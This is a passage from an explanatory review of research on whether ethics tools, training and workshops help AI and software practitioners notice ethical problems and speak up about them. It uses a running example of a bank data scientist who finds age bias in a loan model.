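Boyd and Shilton turn to groups because people design technology together. One person may notice the gap in the loan model, another may know that many retired customers have steady pensions, and a third may know who can change the launch date. A survey of each person separately would miss whether and how they combine what they know. Boyd and Shilton recommend watching teams at work and searching old emails and discussion forums for moments when somebody raised an ethical point and others took it up. Progress has been slow even in their own work.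 When Boyd ran an experiment with datasheets, which are documents that describe a set of training data, she still observed engineers one at a time.

Studying teams does make results harder to interpret. If a junior member sees the age gap but says nothing because a senior colleague has already called the model finished, an observer would record that the team noticed nothing. The cause would be silence, the third step in the chain, which training everyone to notice more wouldn't fix. Researchers would need to ask each member privately what they had seen.

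### When acting is part of the definition

Applying the term to design work has also broadened its meaning. For Rest, sensitivity is only the first component of his model. Boyd's dissertation defines it as engineers' propensity to "notice, analyze, and act on socially impactful aspects of their work". Boyd's review with Shilton ends its definition slightly earlier, at the decision about what to do, but it describes Rest's account of judgement as having three phases: working out the ideal course of action, deciding what one actually intends to do, and carrying it out. Those phases match Rest's second, third and fourth components, so on this reading ethical sensitivity has grown to cover nearly the whole model.

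Whether the definition of sensitivity includes acting affects what a study can discover. In a hypothetical study, 100 engineers review a flawed model, 40 notice the flaw and 20 of those raise it. On Rest's definition, 40 engineers are sensitive to the flaw and half of them act. If sensitivity includes acting, only 20 are sensitive, and all of them act by definition. The 20 who noticed the flaw and kept quiet are then counted with the 60 who never noticed it.

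Now suppose the company promises a fair hearing to anyone who reports a problem, and the number of people who raise the flaw goes up from 20 to 30. Ethical sensitivity has risen by half on the broad definition, even though nobody has noticed anything new.

Existing tests partly mix noticing a moral issue with being willing to act on it. One test for counselling supervisors in Jordan's review scores responses from one, for not mentioning the moral issue, to five, for recommending action on it. A supervisor who saw the issue clearly but made no recommendation because it seemed pointless would lose marks. In a test for business managers, one of the three statements used to measure moral awareness was "I would definitely report this situation" to an ethics committee. Any link between scores on these tests and willingness to speak up therefore comes partly from how the tests are designed.

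There is a fair case for the broad definition. Boyd and Shilton want to connect how designers think with the features of what they build, and a measure of noticing alone can't do that. Researchers can keep the definition broad and avoid the circularity by reporting separate scores for recognition, particularisation and judgement. They should also be careful with the word "act", since the studies of judgement in the review relied mostly on opinions and stated intentions. In 27 of them, participants evaluated an action in general or something another person had done.

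A single overall score could mislead a company that is evaluating a toolkit. An improvement might mean that its engineers now notice more problems, or that they are more willing to recommend action on the problems they already noticed. And if the data scientist moved to a team whose manager dismissed every concern, and she eventually stopped raising concerns, her sensitivity would fall on the broad definition even if she still noticed everything she had before.

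## Whether tools, training and workshops make a difference

There is better evidence that ethics tools, courses and workshops help people notice problems than that they lead to lasting changes in products. A small experiment suggests that a document describing a dataset helps engineers notice its problems sooner, and students rate their own ethical awareness higher after training. But when researchers asked software developers what they would do in a difficult situation, a code of ethics made no detectable difference to their answers. Detailed accounts describe workshops and design meetings on real projects, but none compares what those teams released with what similar teams released without such help.

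### Noticing problems in a dataset

Boyd ran her experiment with datasheets, which are documents describing a set of training data, in July 2020. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning data, eight of them students, through a meetup group, online forums and referrals. She asked them to plan a system for a national chain of jewellery shops, with one model to detect faces and another to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received the same 171 photographs as possible training data. Boyd had chosen them so that 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people, which could make the system less accurate for women and people who are not white.

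Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 participants, chosen at random, and none to the other 12. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked. She then interviewed them, and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

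Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet mentioned an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is big, but the study was very small. If the datasheet had no effect, randomly splitting these 23 people would still give the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15 per cent of the time.

Four of the seven raised their first issue while they were reading the datasheet, so it probably prompted them. But it more or less stated two of the problems. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had also named an issue. The only participant who never named one was in the datasheet group and hadn't opened the document. The engineers mostly knew about such problems already, and the datasheet seems to have affected when they thought of them. The timing could still matter a great deal at the bank, where no interviewer will ask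 the data scientist whether she has noticed a problem.

The study's timing may also have affected the results. Protests over the killing of George Floyd were in the news, and Boyd notes that race and policing may have been on participants' minds more than usual. Engineers in both groups might have noticed fewer ethical issues in another year.

People who noticed an issue could also still disagree about it. One participant with a datasheet found the jewellery project morally acceptable because it would help law enforcement. Another worried that police who already suspected a customer might mistake his wallet for a gun. The datasheet described the photographs, so it couldn't settle a disagreement about the police.

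### Training and courses

Training studies report larger effects, but the largest comes from a weak test. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online discussion system in which three students talk with three AI participants while another AI program chairs. Each AI participant has a fixed outlook: one focuses mainly on people who might be left out, one on duties and principles, and one on what is practical.

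The researchers tried the system with 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea, who worked in 15 groups. The students imagined they were designing a smart lens with a tiny camera to help people remember things. They listed the people it would affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, and discussed problems and solutions. Just before and after the session, they rated themselves on eight statements, four about awareness of ethical issues and four about reasoning through consequences. Their ratings rose for both awareness (*d* = 1.43) and reasoning (*d* = 1.28).

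Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. If an average rose from 3.5 to 4.2 and the standard deviation was 0.5, *d* would be 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. Researchers conventionally call a *d* above 0.8 large. With before-and-after scores, they can divide by the standard deviation of either people's scores or the changes in those scores. The two methods can give very different answers, so a *d* from before-and-after scores is hard to compare with one from a study of two separate groups.

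A large *d* also doesn't show what caused the change, and this study had no control group. The students had just spent an hour discussing the ethics of a product when they rated their agreement with statements such as "I recognize that product and AI design often raise ethical issues", so we would expect them to agree more strongly than before. Nobody tested whether they could find more problems in a new design, whereas the dental test, despite its limits, does measure what students can find.

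Seo and colleagues acknowledge these limits and explain why it is difficult to isolate the effect of the AI participants. Removing them would also halve the size of the group, and replacing them with three more students would change several other things at once. A simpler control group that completed both surveys before its discussion would still have shown how much scores rise without any training. It wouldn't have solved the other problem, that students can guess what answers the researchers hope for.

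A less flattering result in the discussion logs is that students put 59 of their 74 questions, or 80 per cent, to the AI participants. Each student could question three AI participants and two other students, so choosing at random would have produced about 60 per cent. Students explained that questioning a person might seem confrontational, whereas questioning an AI was less of an emotional burden. The data scientist at the bank has to have an awkward conversation with a person, and a session that lets students avoid such conversations gives them little practice at them.

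In *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025) found a more modest difference between 67 students from a semester-long technology ethics course at an American university and 315 control students at the same university. At the end of the semester, each student read four short descriptions of products, such as facial recognition software. Two of the descriptions mentioned ethical concerns. The students rated how far the situations raised moral issues on a scale from one to seven. Those from the course averaged 5.77 and the control students 5.20.

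The descriptions that left out the ethical concerns are closest to an ordinary model review. Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups on these descriptions alone. But the analysis didn't show that the gap was smaller for these descriptions than for the others, so the study may have had too few students from the course to tell whether the groups differed here.

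The students had also chosen to take the course, so they may have been more alert to ethics from the start. The researchers had planned to compare scores from the beginning and end of the semester, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys. Those 33 showed little sign of differing from the control students at the outset on measures of individual differences such as thinking style.

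### What people say they would do

In the same survey, students from the course said they would deliberate more, rely less on intuition and consult people with different perspectives when making decisions. They gave more weight to society's goals than the other students did (5.72 against 5.36) and less to the organisation's (4.74 against 5.13). But their answers had no consequences for them, and Foster-Hanson and colleagues ask whether students will keep to these priorities once they are "employees with bills to pay".

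Telling people to consider a professional code of ethics did not significantly change their stated choices in one experiment, according to the researchers' university (NC State, 2018). The experiment tested the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes for its members. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

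The participants answered straight after reading the code, when any effect should have been strongest. Still, if the two groups were about the same size, a study of 168 people would usually detect a difference of a little over 0.4 standard deviations but would often miss a smaller one. The experiment also tested only a single reading of a general code, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a checklist written for a particular product or from a code that an employer enforces.

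Limited evidence suggests that examples work better than principles. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software research, describes a follow-up analysis in which participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and nobody had assigned the stories at random, so the result may reflect that people who follow news about misconduct in technology already care more about it. Researchers could easily test the idea properly by giving half of a group the stories and the other half something else to read.

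### Seventy workshops at Google

The most extensive evidence from commercial projects comes from inside Google. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) examined more than 70 workshops that they and their colleagues ran between 2019 and 2025 for about 1,000 people from product and research teams. The workshops aim to develop moral imagination, which here means recognising that one's view of a decision is limited and imagining other ways to see it.

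A workshop lasts one or two days. Facilitators first write a story about how the team's technology might affect people in the future, and participants play users, regulators or people who want to misuse it. The team then discusses which values are at stake and who is responsible for what. Finally, the team writes "Responsibility Objectives", which commit it to specific investigations, design changes or reviews and can go into its ordinary planning documents. At the bank, someone might play a retired applicant, and the team might commit to comparing refusal rates by age before every release.

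Lange and colleagues argue that whether a workshop engages engineers depends on epistemic trust, meaning how far practitioners regard the workshop, its facilitators and its content as credible, relevant and practical. They divide this trust into five parts and identify 23 "failure modes", or ways a workshop can lose it. The table gives some examples.

| Part of epistemic trust | How a workshop can lose it |
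|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion of fairness never reaches the team's own technical choices |
| Inclusivity | Senior engineers dominate and junior colleagues defer to them |
| Agency | Participants say the issue is for managers, lawyers or users to deal with |
| Authority | A facilitator misunderstands the technology, so engineers stop listening |
| Alignment | The team is close to a deadline and treats ethics as a luxury |

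Facilitators can correct some of these failures during a workshop. In one workshop, a senior manager talked over his team, defended decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the group chat while everyone else was supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators began collecting written answers before each discussion and invited junior engineers to speak by name. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were openly challenging the manager's account. They had evidently kept their concerns to themselves that morning. But the manager remained in charge after the facilitators left.

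Whether a workshop had lasting influence depended heavily on whether the team wrote its objectives into its quarterly goals or product requirements. When teams did this, Lange and colleagues found signs of continued attention in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general conversation typically left little trace. One team was a partial exception. A corporate restructuring made its objectives irrelevant, but it had also made a presentation and an internal website, which later interested neighbouring teams.

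Writing commitments into plans may make those commitments effective, but a team can usually do so only if whoever controls the plan agrees. The teams with written objectives may simply have been the ones whose managers already cared. Participation was voluntary, and a team lead or product manager often arranged the workshop, so in many cases somebody with a say over the work already supported the workshop before it started, which the data scientist at the bank can't assume.

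The theory of epistemic trust also defines trust partly by an outcome it is meant to explain. According to the theory, trust leads to engagement, which leads to better outcomes, including follow-through after the workshop. But one listed sign of trust is that participants put the workshop's results into project documents and take follow-up action, so follow-through can't be used to show that trust produces it. The broad definition of ethical sensitivity has the same problem.

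Lange and colleagues call team-level trust "necessary but not sufficient" for responsible innovation. It is easy to accept that trust isn't sufficient, since a trusted workshop can't settle a conflict between a company's revenue and its values. But the evidence doesn't show that trust is necessary. A team that thinks an ethics session is a waste of time will still fix a model if a regulator or a senior manager insists.

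The paper acknowledges most of its other weaknesses. The evidence consists mainly of workshop materials, facilitators' notes and interviews, and the facilitators had a stake in the programme's success. There was no control group or formal measure of outcomes. Facilitators checked whether teams had carried out their objectives only where they could, so nobody knows how many of the 70 workshops changed a product. Although the list of failure modes can't show that workshops work, it is still useful to anyone planning one.

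### Ethics as part of routine design work

Katie Shilton has looked for ethical discussion within design work itself, rather than in workshops that take people away from it. She calls the routine practices that open such discussions "values levers". Her fieldwork is probably the strongest evidence that people on a design team can influence what it builds, because she spent years with teams that were still making their technical decisions.

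In *Blended, not Bossy*, Shilton and Anderson draw on three university projects. From 2007 to 2010, Shilton worked alongside 20 computer scientists and statisticians who were developing ways to collect data with mobile phones. In 2011 she joined a project to design an alternative to the protocol that carries data across the internet. In 2014 she and Anderson began working with engineers on a device for testing blood at home. Shilton both studied each project and took part in it as an advocate for ethical discussion.

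Shilton consistently found that mixing disciplines led teams to talk more about values. Statisticians on the phone project helped developers think about what their data represented. A legal scholar on the internet project got the team talking about developers' power in relation to existing law. Regular progress meetings on the blood-testing project also helped, because Shilton and Anderson could ask about privacy or trust when engineers reported on the device, while the design could still change.

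One of these discussions was about how to display a vitamin level. A compressed scale makes an abnormal result look close to normal, and an expanded one makes it look alarming. An engineer could easily treat this as a layout question. The researchers got the team to discuss the implications and began testing whether users understood and trusted different displays. The team was about to make this decision and had the authority to make it without going to an executive.

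The bank could use the same approach by adding refusal rates by age to the standard report for every model review. This would put the gap on the agenda, so it would be easier to notice and the data scientist wouldn't have to raise it. The head of lending would still have to agree to a delay.

Routine practices can also close down ethical discussion. The phone project held focus groups with cyclists in Los Angeles about an app that would record their routes, including where they lived and worked. Very few mentioned privacy, and some developers took this as proof that users didn't care about it. But the prototypes showed only the app's screens and gave no sign that somebody could share, steal or sell the stored data. A more junior colleague without Shilton's knowledge of the subject might have found it hard to argue with what looked like evidence from users.

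The conditions were also unusually favourable. The teams were doing academic research, and Shilton's job rewarded her for thinking about values. Shilton and Anderson describe the role as expensive and privileged. There was no comparison team without an advocate, and the researchers were partly studying their own influence. Most of the examples above end with a better discussion or a new test, so they are clearer evidence that ethical questions entered the design process than that the product changed.

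### Why so few studies measure effects

Developers of ethics tools evaluate them mostly for usability. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. They chose the tools for variety from a list of 243, so the results describe a range of practice but not precise rates for the field. The 27 included software for measuring fairness, documentation templates and workshop guides, and 15 came from industry.

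The review distinguishes between a tool's usability, efficacy and effectiveness. *Usability* is how easily people can use it. *Efficacy* is whether it can produce the desired result in ideal conditions, such as those in a laboratory. *Effectiveness* is whether using it causes that result in a particular real setting. A fairness tool could be pleasant to use and help people find a bias planted in a test, yet change nothing at a company that ignores the tool's findings.

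Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of those described an "initial" assessment, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third simply asserted that its workshop guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

A good usability score can even count against a tool. Many of these tools aim to interrupt people's usual way of working, but their designers often test whether the tools fit into it without extra effort. Berman and colleagues cite a publication that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. It noted that automation was more efficient but might leave users with a poorer understanding, because they explored less.

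The typical evaluation also leaves out the people who could overrule the participant. Researchers often watched one person at a time use a tool on a public dataset, and several used a loan scenario similar to the bank's. In one study, researchers told participants that they were their team's decision-maker, then had them review a team member's analysis. This makes the experiment manageable, but participants don't have to raise a concern and win agreement.

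The effects of tools, training and workshops are hard to evaluate for practical reasons. Researchers struggle to get access to companies. The people who evaluate a tool are often the ones who built it, and they have little money for either job. The field also has no agreed measure of success. In *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, Gavornik and Podroužek, who have run ethics workshops with developers of AI systems, call for consistent ways to trace how such workshops affect practitioners' ethical sensitivity.

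### What a trial would need

A trial can also be smaller if it measures noticing rather than finished products. Suppose a toolkit raises the chance of noticing a problem from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other steps keep the invented values from the earlier table. A trial that measures only noticing would need about 94 problems in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold. The share of problems that end in a lasting fix would rise only from 3.2 to 4.8 per cent, so a trial that measures lasting fixes would need about 2,350 problems in each group, 25 times as many. In practice it would have to be larger still, because problems in the same team share a manager and a deadline and so are not independent.

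A single company therefore probably couldn't run a conclusive trial of a toolkit that affects only noticing. It would be more feasible to test something with a larger effect on the final result. If a new procedure raised the decision-maker's chance of agreeing from 0.25 to 0.75, as in the earlier example, about 225 problems in each group would be enough before allowing for teams.

Such a trial should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues talk to each other and a manager's decision affects the whole team. Four groups would be better than two, with one receiving the toolkit, one a guarantee that someone with authority to delay the launch will answer every concern in writing, one both, and one neither. Comparing them would show whether helping people notice problems has more effect when somebody has to respond, as the arithmetic of the chain suggests.

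The researchers would also need to know which problems each design had. If they counted only the concerns that people raised, a team that noticed nothing would appear to have nothing to fix. Independent reviewers could examine a copy of each design saved at the start of the trial, without knowing which group the team was in. People affected by the product should help decide what counts as a problem, and Berman and colleagues make a similar suggestion about judging whether a tool has worked. If the reviewers found a serious danger before launch, they would have to report it, even if doing so weakened the experiment.

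The trial would then record how far each problem got towards being fixed. Researchers could privately ask every team member what they had noticed. Project records could show who raised the concern, who decided, what reason they gave and whether the team built the change. The reviewers would check the released product, and again six months later in case somebody had reversed the fix. At the bank, this would mean comparing the refusal rates for older and younger applicants who would have repaid. The trial should also count mistaken concerns and any delays they caused. It should measure moral stress, the strain of facing an ethical demand one can't meet, because a toolkit might add to it.

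Berman and colleagues warn that AI tools and working methods change quickly, which makes it hard to hold conditions steady. But they also point out that education researchers run trials in schools despite teachers' strikes, new policies and pupils who change classes halfway through. A company that plans to introduce a toolkit gradually can run a trial more easily, by choosing at random which teams get it first. The later teams serve as a control group until they receive the toolkit, so every team eventually gets it.

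## Why people who notice a problem may not raise it

Suppose the data scientist at the bank has found the six-point gap, traced it to the employment input and decided that it is wrong, but still hasn't told anyone. Psychologists call the distance between judging what is right and doing it the judgement-action gap. Accounts of it often cite the statistic that moral judgement explains about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in moral behaviour.

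### What the 10 to 15 per cent measures

Writers trace the statistic to different sources. Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Practice*, credit the range of 10 to 15 per cent to a 1994 book chapter by the psychologist Stephen Thoma. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019), in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*, give 10 per cent and attribute it, through a later author, to two papers by Augusto Blasi, from 1980 and 1983. A single percentage leaves out the qualifications Blasi made in the first paper, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*. He reviewed studies of delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour, and concluded that on the whole they seemed to support a link between moral reasoning and action, but that this support needed qualifying in each area.

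"Judgement" in much of this research means skill in moral reasoning. In the best-known interview, Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal an expensive drug to save his wife's life, and scored their reasons against six stages of moral development. Such studies compare how people reason about these dilemmas with how they behave elsewhere. The statistic therefore doesn't measure how many people do what they believe is right, or mean that only one in ten people who see a wrong will act on it.

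Explaining 10 or 15 per cent of the variance also sounds like a smaller effect than it is. Ten per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and 15 per cent to about 0.39. Suppose that half of a group of 200 people reason well and half act well. With a correlation of 0.32, 66 of the 100 good reasoners would act well, compared with 34 of the 100 poor ones. Good reasoning would make a difference, but about a third of the good reasoners would still act badly.

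The other 85 or 90 per cent of the variance shouldn't all be attributed to pressure at work, because it also includes everything else that differs between people, as well as errors in measuring both reasoning and behaviour. Variance also reflects only differences. If fear keeps every engineer in an office silent, it explains none of the variance, because their behaviour doesn't vary.

The statistic doesn't measure ethical sensitivity, which might predict behaviour better or worse than moral reasoning does, so it is only indirect evidence about the toolkit assumption. If people who can reason well about a moral problem often fail to act, noticing one is unlikely to be enough on its own.

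Blasi's own explanation adds a step between judgement and action. As Darnell and colleagues describe it, people first ask whether acting is their responsibility, and the answer depends on how central being moral is to their self-image. A wish to be consistent with that self-image then moves them to act. The data scientist could think the age gap is wrong and also think that raising it is the compliance department's job.

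Moral identity alone doesn't ensure that people who notice a problem will raise it, either. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined many studies and found that people with a stronger moral identity were more ready to behave ethically, but moral identity predicted moral action no better than other psychological measures. The link was stronger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, which is a reason for caution with the surveys of developers below.

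### Weighing the cost of speaking

Elizabeth Morrison, a management researcher who has studied employee silence for more than two decades, treats it largely as a decision. According to Pappas and Berne's summary of her work, employees who stay silent are more often weighing what they could lose by speaking up than showing cowardice or bad judgement.

A simple version of the calculation has three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that speaking leads to a fix, *V* how much the fix matters to the person, and *C* what speaking costs her. She speaks if

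*p* × *V* > *C*

If the data scientist values a fair model at 10 and rates the downside of annoying her manager at 3, she needs a better than 30 per cent chance of success to speak up. In the invented figures for the chain, the decision-maker agrees only 25 per cent of the time, so she keeps quiet, though she would speak if the decision-maker agreed half the time.

People rarely make this calculation explicitly, and it leaves out the discomfort of staying silent, which for some people outweighs everything else. But it does show that the data scientist faces the downsides of speaking up whether or not anyone listens, while most of the benefit goes to retired applicants she will never meet.

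She also has to guess *p* and *C*. James Detert and Amy Edmondson argued in 2011 that employees often rely on "implicit voice theories", which are rarely tested assumptions about when it is safe to speak up. Typical ones are that you shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution, go over your boss's head, or embarrass your boss in front of others.

Some of these rules are good manners, and some are accurate in some offices. But a person who always follows a rule never finds out whether it is accurate. If the data scientist believes the head of lending would agree one time in ten, but the real rate is half the time, she won't discover her mistake by staying silent.

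The rule about solid data is particularly awkward for ethical concerns, because waiting for proof makes a concern easier to defend but harder to act on. At the design stage, when the fix was still quick, the data scientist would only have suspected that the employment input disadvantaged older people. By the time she has refusal rates to show, the fix takes three weeks.

### Two surveys of developers

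Miklian and Hoelscher (2026), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley. According to the technology news site IT Brew, a research firm questioned the 421 developers in 2024. Over half had felt regret about a project's social impact, and 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms.

The first question asked about regret over any project at the developer's current company. People can regret a project years after launch, so the answers don't show that half the sample noticed a problem in time and kept quiet about it.

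In their second question, Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers what they would do if they felt "pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work. The example was a security feature that "could be used to surveil citizens". 74 per cent said they would build it, and the other 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

The survey is better evidence about compliance than about silence. IT Brew overstated the results when it reported that most engineers confessed they would "turn a blind eye", because a developer can object to a feature and then build it. One of the answers was to do it "without significant objection". Just over half of social media developers seem to have chosen this, a higher rate than in other sectors, so some of the 74 per cent presumably would have objected first. The question also describes an instruction from above, whereas the data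 scientist has found that retired applicants are being refused by accident.

Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty, or a belief that somebody else would build the feature anyway. The survey results don't show which of these reasons applied, though each calls for a different remedy. The researchers call the findings exploratory because the sample wasn't random and respondents may have given answers that made them look good. If they did, the true rate of compliance is probably higher than 74 per cent.

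Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers worry about whether they could find another job, and that many ignore problems because their salaries are high. Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, also spoke to IT Brew and suggested talking privately to a manager and perhaps asking to move to another project. A transfer may ease the developer's conscience, but at the bank it would leave the loan model with someone who might not have noticed the gap.

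A second survey, reported in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It covered 217 software practitioners from several parts of the world, recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific. Of the 123 who said their employer's software raised ethical issues, only 19 per cent said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. In the same group, a quarter rarely or never felt able to intervene, and 61 per cent felt that their opinions were valued. Among those who answered a question about results, 27 per cent said their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

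Most people who saw a problem say they told somebody senior about it at least some of the time, which suggests that silence is not universal. But these figures are shares of people rather than of concerns, so someone who raised only half of their concerns would still count among those who speak up. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as influencing a product.

Practitioners who shared their views more often also tended to say that those views changed the product more often, with a rank correlation of 0.585. This is equally consistent with people speaking up more where it has an effect, persistent people eventually getting their way, or respondents with a positive outlook giving higher answers to both questions.

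Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their feedback had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues take this as a sign that marginalised practitioners are both more sensitive to ethical issues and more able to act on them. This is hard to tell from the sample, because white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South together made up more than half of it. Gender and race therefore overlapped heavily with where people lived, a problem the researchers themselves warn about. Women and Black respondents also reported more discussion of ethics when they joined their companies, so they may simply have worked in places where it was easier to speak up.

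### Deadlines and careers

In a study published in 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Fairness work in these practitioners' companies depended on individual advocates and improvised processes, and, as Olson and colleagues summarise it, organisational culture undermined their efforts. Delivery deadlines and fear for their careers discouraged people from speaking up.

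The study predates current AI products and much of the regulation that now applies to them, so it can't show how common these pressures are in 2026. A newer survey by Olson and colleagues gives some support for the point about deadlines. Of the 22 respondents who said their employer gave most weight to release dates when developing features, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. Respondents whose employers put quality first reported less interference. The release-date group is tiny, but the result is in the expected direction.

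Raising a concern close to a deadline also makes work harder for the whole team. If the data scientist asks for three of the remaining four weeks, her colleagues may have to work late, miss a target or explain a delay they didn't cause. She may like them and need their help on the next project. Even with a reasonable manager, she could decide that raising the concern isn't worth the awkwardness.

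People fear more for their careers when losing a job would hurt them more. David Widder and colleagues report that financial insecurity and dependence on a work visa make some practitioners more cautious. Two engineers with the same ethical sensitivity, judgement and manager could therefore reasonably make different choices about whether to raise a problem.

Madaio and colleagues thought that a checklist might give a lone advocate a formal process to point to. It is easier to say "we have to fill in this section" than "I think we should delay the launch". But this works only if the company expects teams to complete the checklist, so a data scientist who downloads one on her own initiative doesn't get this benefit.

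### When an ethics toolkit adds to the strain

A toolkit can make people less sure of what their job is, even when their employer backs it. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, studied a technical team in the government of a large European city, which had written a manifesto on the responsible use of data and developed a toolkit to go with it. One researcher worked alongside the city's teams for five weeks, starting in autumn 2023, and joined meetings online before and after.

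The toolkit is a four-step workshop. A team first states what its project is for and whom it serves, then connects the project to the manifesto's values. Next, it rates itself on each value and lists the risks, and finally it chooses ways to reduce them. Afterwards, one member keeps the process going. In this team of five, that was a data scientist the paper calls Nadine.

Nadine's main task was to turn ideas from the workshops into entries on the backlog, the list the team used to plan each three weeks of work. The team wouldn't consider any idea that wasn't on it. She had to decide how to word each entry, what the first step should be and who should take part. In the entry for a route planner for people with impaired mobility, for instance, she noted that a designer should help define a second type of user, because she worried that somebody would forget. Her colleagues appreciated the work,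 but she disliked having a title that made her the owner of ethics, which she said felt "heavy".

City employees generally relied on the legal department to decide whether a project was acceptable. The workshops taught the technical team to recognise problems that were legal but still seemed wrong. However, the team as a whole had no right to change or stop a project because of such problems. Its members became informal gatekeepers who had to judge which worries to take to management. Some of the choices were political, and civil servants in the city have to refer those to elected decision-makers.

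One project used computer vision to measure how much room pavements leave for wheelchairs. After building the model, the team realised that it could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, so the city could use it to fine people without making the pavements any more accessible. One member wondered afterwards, "Should we even do this?" In another case, senior managers wanted an in-house version of ChatGPT, and the team kept asking who it was for and why the city needed it.

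Rattay and colleagues describe the team's anxiety and frustration as moral stress, a term from management research that also covers being unsure whether one can meet a moral obligation. Studies of nurses link a similar strain to avoiding morally difficult situations and to leaving the profession. This suggests that practitioners who learn from a toolkit to see more problems than they can do anything about may eventually prefer not to raise them.

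Rattay and colleagues didn't see strain lead to silence in the team they studied. The team kept running workshops, its members supported one another, and they used the toolkit to push for changes to projects. The team was unusually willing, and its employer had spent five years on the effort. This makes the stress more striking, but it also means the team was unlikely to include people who gave up. The researchers suspect that overwhelmed teams may stop using the toolkit after the first workshop. Studying those teams would better test whether the strain leads to silence.

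### Getting tired of asking

People who do speak up can become worn out. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, is based on interviews with nine AI practitioners. Several were exhausted from arguing for fairness in organisations that focused mainly on performance targets and rapid delivery. "You get tired of bringing up fairness," said one, who found that ethics always came second to delivery. Another said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy."

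Malone-Gawu calls this ethical fatigue. Women and members of racial minorities reported more of it when their colleagues expected them to represent inclusive views on everyone's behalf. If Olson and colleagues are right that they speak up more, they may also become fatigued sooner.

People who notice a problem may stay silent because they are afraid or because they are tired of being ignored. Fear can keep someone from ever finding out whether it is safe to speak. A tired employee has already spoken up, perhaps a dozen times, and may have a fairly accurate idea of how often anyone listens. If a data scientist's manager shelves her first three concerns, it is reasonable for her to keep the fourth to herself. A company that counts reported concerns would then see the number fall and might conclude that its models had improved.

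The evidence on ethical fatigue is limited. It was a supplementary finding in a study about bias, and nine interviews are too few to show how common it is or how many people stop raising concerns because of it. No one followed the practitioners over time to see whether fatigue changed what they did.

### What better skills can and can't do

Some people stay silent because they don't know what to say, which is something they can learn. Laura Duckett and Muriel Ryden, who wrote about nursing education, proposed adding a fifth component to Rest's four, the interpersonal skill to carry out a moral decision tactfully. Pappas and Berne tried to teach 84 engineering undergraduates a similar skill in a course that used Giving Voice to Values, a method by the business educator Mary Gentile. The method starts from the assumption that students already know the right thing to do and focuses on how to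 get it done.

Students write out what they would say, rehearse it, coach each other and prepare for the excuses they are likely to hear. The data scientist could practise answering "let's look at it after launch" by offering to retrain the model in two weeks instead of three, or by asking for a written date for the fix.

The students' confidence in raising concerns rose from 4.18 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, and their stated intention to speak up rose from 4.02 to 5.01. Their average score in simulated scenarios rose from 10.6 to 13.8 out of 20. The share of written reflections with a concrete plan for escalating a concern rose from 31 to 47 per cent, so more than half still lacked one.

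Pappas and Berne report an effect size of *d* = 0.78 for students' confidence. This matches dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains; dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores would give about 1.3. The study had no comparison group, and students may have learned what a good answer looks like without becoming more likely to give one to a real manager.

The course's designers don't think skill in speaking up is enough. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum between internal capabilities, which are a person's own skills and dispositions, and combined capabilities, which also need the right external conditions. Their example is a bicycle, which is useless to someone who can't ride, and also useless where the community forbids cycling or the roads are impassable. Likewise, a course in speaking up develops only the internal capability.

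The table applies this to the barriers the data scientist might face.

| Barrier | What skill can change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know whom to tell or how | Most of the problem | A company with nobody to tell |
| She assumes that speaking is unsafe | She can test the assumption with a small question in private | The danger, if she was right |
| The launch is close | She can ask for a smaller fix | The cost of any delay |
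| Her role is unclear | She can ask who decides | Managers who won't say |
| She is tired of refusals | She may win a few more cases | A manager who keeps refusing |
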